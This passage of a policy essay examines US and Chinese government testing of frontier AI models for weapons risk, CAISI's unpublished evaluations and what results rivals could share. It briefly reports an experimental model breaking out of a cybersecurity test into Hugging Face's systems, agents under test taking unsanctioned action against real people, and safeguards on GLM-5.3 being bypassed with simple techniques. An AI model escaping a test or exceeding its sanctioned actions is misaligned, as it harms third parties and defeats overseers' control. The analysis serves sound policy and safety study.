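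By May 2026, CAISI had agreements with five American developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had published evaluations focused on fewer than ten models. If each of those models counts as one evaluation, CAISI itself had not published at least three-quarters of its work. The agreements allow tests before and after release, including in classified settings (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

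One innocent explanation is that American developers volunteer their models. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model with its safeguards off expects discretion, and it might not lend the next one if CAISI embarrassed it in public. CAISI can test Chinese open-weight models without the developer's cooperation. This explains the silence about unreleased models fairly well, but is less convincing for models that have been on sale for months, because CAISI could test the public version as an ordinary customer.

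Another explanation is that results for the strongest models reveal the most to a rival. A Chinese agency can run its own tests on GLM-5.2, so it learns little from CAISI's score, but it can't easily test a closed American model with the system-level safeguards off. Yet CAISI has published that kind of result since the halt. The GLM-5.2 assessment includes, for comparison, Mythos Preview's score on building browser exploits with those safeguards off. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives the American results only as averages for unnamed models, though this may just reflect UK AISI's habit of pooling results. Since CAISI was willing to publish Mythos Preview's score as a comparison, fear of revealing such scores can't be the whole reason there is no report on the model itself.

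A third possible explanation is that the administration prefers to publicize the weaknesses of Chinese products. Lutnick's remarks about the DeepSeek evaluation fit this, but no document shows that anyone withheld an American result for commercial reasons. All three explanations could be partly true.

CAISI's reports show how often GLM-5.2 complied with sensitive biology requests, with American models for comparison. But readers can't learn from them whether CAISI thinks any American model is past a weapons threshold, or what it found in the models that companies decided not to release.

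British practice shows that the silence is avoidable. UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said this had attracted interest from other countries and that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. In December the institute published results for Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra alongside those for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since June, therefore, new government results for American models have come from Britain.

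Officials in Washington can keep CAISI's scores private, but this secrecy achieves less because a rival can still read UK AISI's. The rival's access depends on developers continuing to cooperate with Britain, though, and Anthropic had already released one model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it.

CAISI has also moved closer to the White House. In October the administration was planning to transfer three senior CAISI officials there to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the center could gain prominence and perhaps money. The center's budget is about one-eighth that of its British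 counterpart, and it has lacked a permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but officials have little need to do so when they can leave a report unpublished.

### What Chinese institutions say about weapons risk

China is not a member of the international network, so it takes no part in the network's joint tests or its work on best practice. Xi Jinping has proposed a separate forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 he promised to work through it with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Countries can cooperate on building and using AI without comparing their tests for weapons risks, so the new organization won't necessarily lead to shared testing with China.

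In official documents, Chinese and Western institutions describe the weapons danger in similar terms. Version 2.0 of China's national AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, lists the risk of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, which extremist groups and terrorists could then use. This is close to the criterion ministers adopted in Seoul, and both leave out state programs.

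The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy focused on AI safety, wrote a more technical framework for developers in July 2025. It covers risks including cyberattacks and biological threats. Its "red line" thresholds mark risks that a developer should not accept, and its "yellow line" thresholds give earlier warning. This structure resembles the American companies' safety policies. However, a developer could follow either Chinese framework without showing any results to a foreign institute.

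When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights and gave safety as a reason. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, as far as they knew, no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. By mid-September the weights were public. Fasano and colleagues then used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. Even if testers with less stake in the result found a lower rate, the screening and monitoring would not stop someone who runs the model on their own machine.

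Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and were due to meet again in the United States in the last full week of September, when Hall expected them to discuss AI safety. But they could endorse AI safety in general without settling the harder question of whether an American tester may share a biology result with a Chinese one.

### An interest that rivals share

Under the usual proposal for cooperation, both governments would keep non-state actors from getting help with weapons. Neither government wants terrorists to have a virus or a nerve agent. Security Council Resolution 1540 binds both, and the Chinese framework and the Seoul statement name much the same users. A joint effort wouldn't require either side to trust the other's armed forces.

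The shared interest is much stronger for some weapons than for others. A contagious pathogen released by a small group in Chicago could reach Shanghai within days, so each government would protect its own people by preventing an attack on the other. A chemical attack would stay where it happened. A criminal gang that hacks only American hospitals does China no direct harm, and a government may tolerate or even use such a gang. Rivals therefore have the least reason to share results on cyberattacks, the only subject of the new American benchmark. The case for cooperation is strongest in biology, where the least information about tests is public.

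But biology tests also reveal a lot. Such a test is based on a map of a weapons pathway, which a state program could use as a list of problems that foreign experts consider hard and places where AI might help. Limiting discussions to terrorists doesn't remove this difficulty, because a protocol that would help a terrorist could also save a government laboratory some time. American officials who believe that China never verified the end of its old offensive program will be reluctant to share such a map, and Chinese officials presumably have their own suspicions.

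This objection applies much more to some parts of an evaluation than to others:

| Part of the evaluation | What defenders gain | What a rival or attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, record-keeping and reports of testing accidents | Safer tests and comparable scores | Very little |
| Whether a model is past an agreed threshold | Warning that they need to prepare | Knowledge that the capability exists |
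| Refusal and jailbreak rates | A reason to fix or avoid a model | A guide to which model is easiest to misuse |
| Questions and the map of a weapons pathway | The ability to repeat the test | Hard steps, and where AI helps with them |
| Prompts, software and full transcripts | The ability to check every detail | Something close to a working tool |

The first row is the obvious place for rivals to start sharing, and recent accidents give them a reason to. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Hall reports that the site's staff first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but switched to a Chinese open-weight model because safety restrictions kept the American ones from examining part of the attacker's code. UK AISI has also disclosed an incident in which AI agents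 under test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. No enemy planned either event, and the same thing could happen in a Chinese laboratory. A warning about how an agent escaped might contain some sensitive detail, but testers could describe most of the lessons without it.

The last row is the most dangerous to share. Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that can let it run code and act by itself. An institute that handed over its best harness would improve both the other side's tests and its agents.

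For the rows in between, the two sides might share a test's result without sharing the test itself. In March 2026 CAISI began working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. An American institute could put its questions into a sealed computing environment that neither side could inspect, and a Chinese developer could put in its model. Both would receive only the result, such as whether the model was past an agreed threshold. The American side would have to trust that the developer had supplied its real model instead of a weaker one. An open-weight model would avoid this problem, because both sides can check that they have the same file.

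### Measuring what a report gives away

Both sides make claims about what readers do with a result, and researchers could test some of them. The method would be the one they already use for uplift, with the draft report in place of the model. An institute would give cleared specialists a set of harmless stand-in tasks and show the report to a random half of them. What the report gives away is then

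leak = P(success with the report) − P(success without it)

Both groups should have the internet and the best models already available. A second trial could measure whether security teams with the report repair more of the important flaws in a month than teams without it. The institute should publish a bare score if it helps defenders and its leak is close to zero, and should withhold the map of the weapons pathway if its leak is large. The first trial would miss the kind of help in the opening example, where an agency learns only that a project can work. Researchers could estimate that help by asking experienced program managers, before and after they read the report, which projects they would fund.

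The reason for the asymmetry in CAISI's publications is easier to test. The center could adopt one written rule for every country's models, such as publishing a summary of capabilities and safeguards within 60 days of a model's public release, with dangerous details removed. If officials accepted the rule and began to publish summaries of American models, the main obstacle would probably have been the confidentiality of unreleased models. If they kept publishing full reports on Chinese models but refused to cover comparable American ones already on sale, commercial or political motives would become the more likely explanation.

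American and Chinese testers could start small by running the same harmless biology tasks on the same open-weight model and exchanging only their scores and statistical methods. If the scores matched and the exchange revealed little sensitive information, they could move on to sharing thresholds. If the scores differed, they would learn whether the prompts, the grading or the software was the cause. If a government refused even this exchange, critics would have good reason to doubt that it gives much weight to the shared danger from terrorists.
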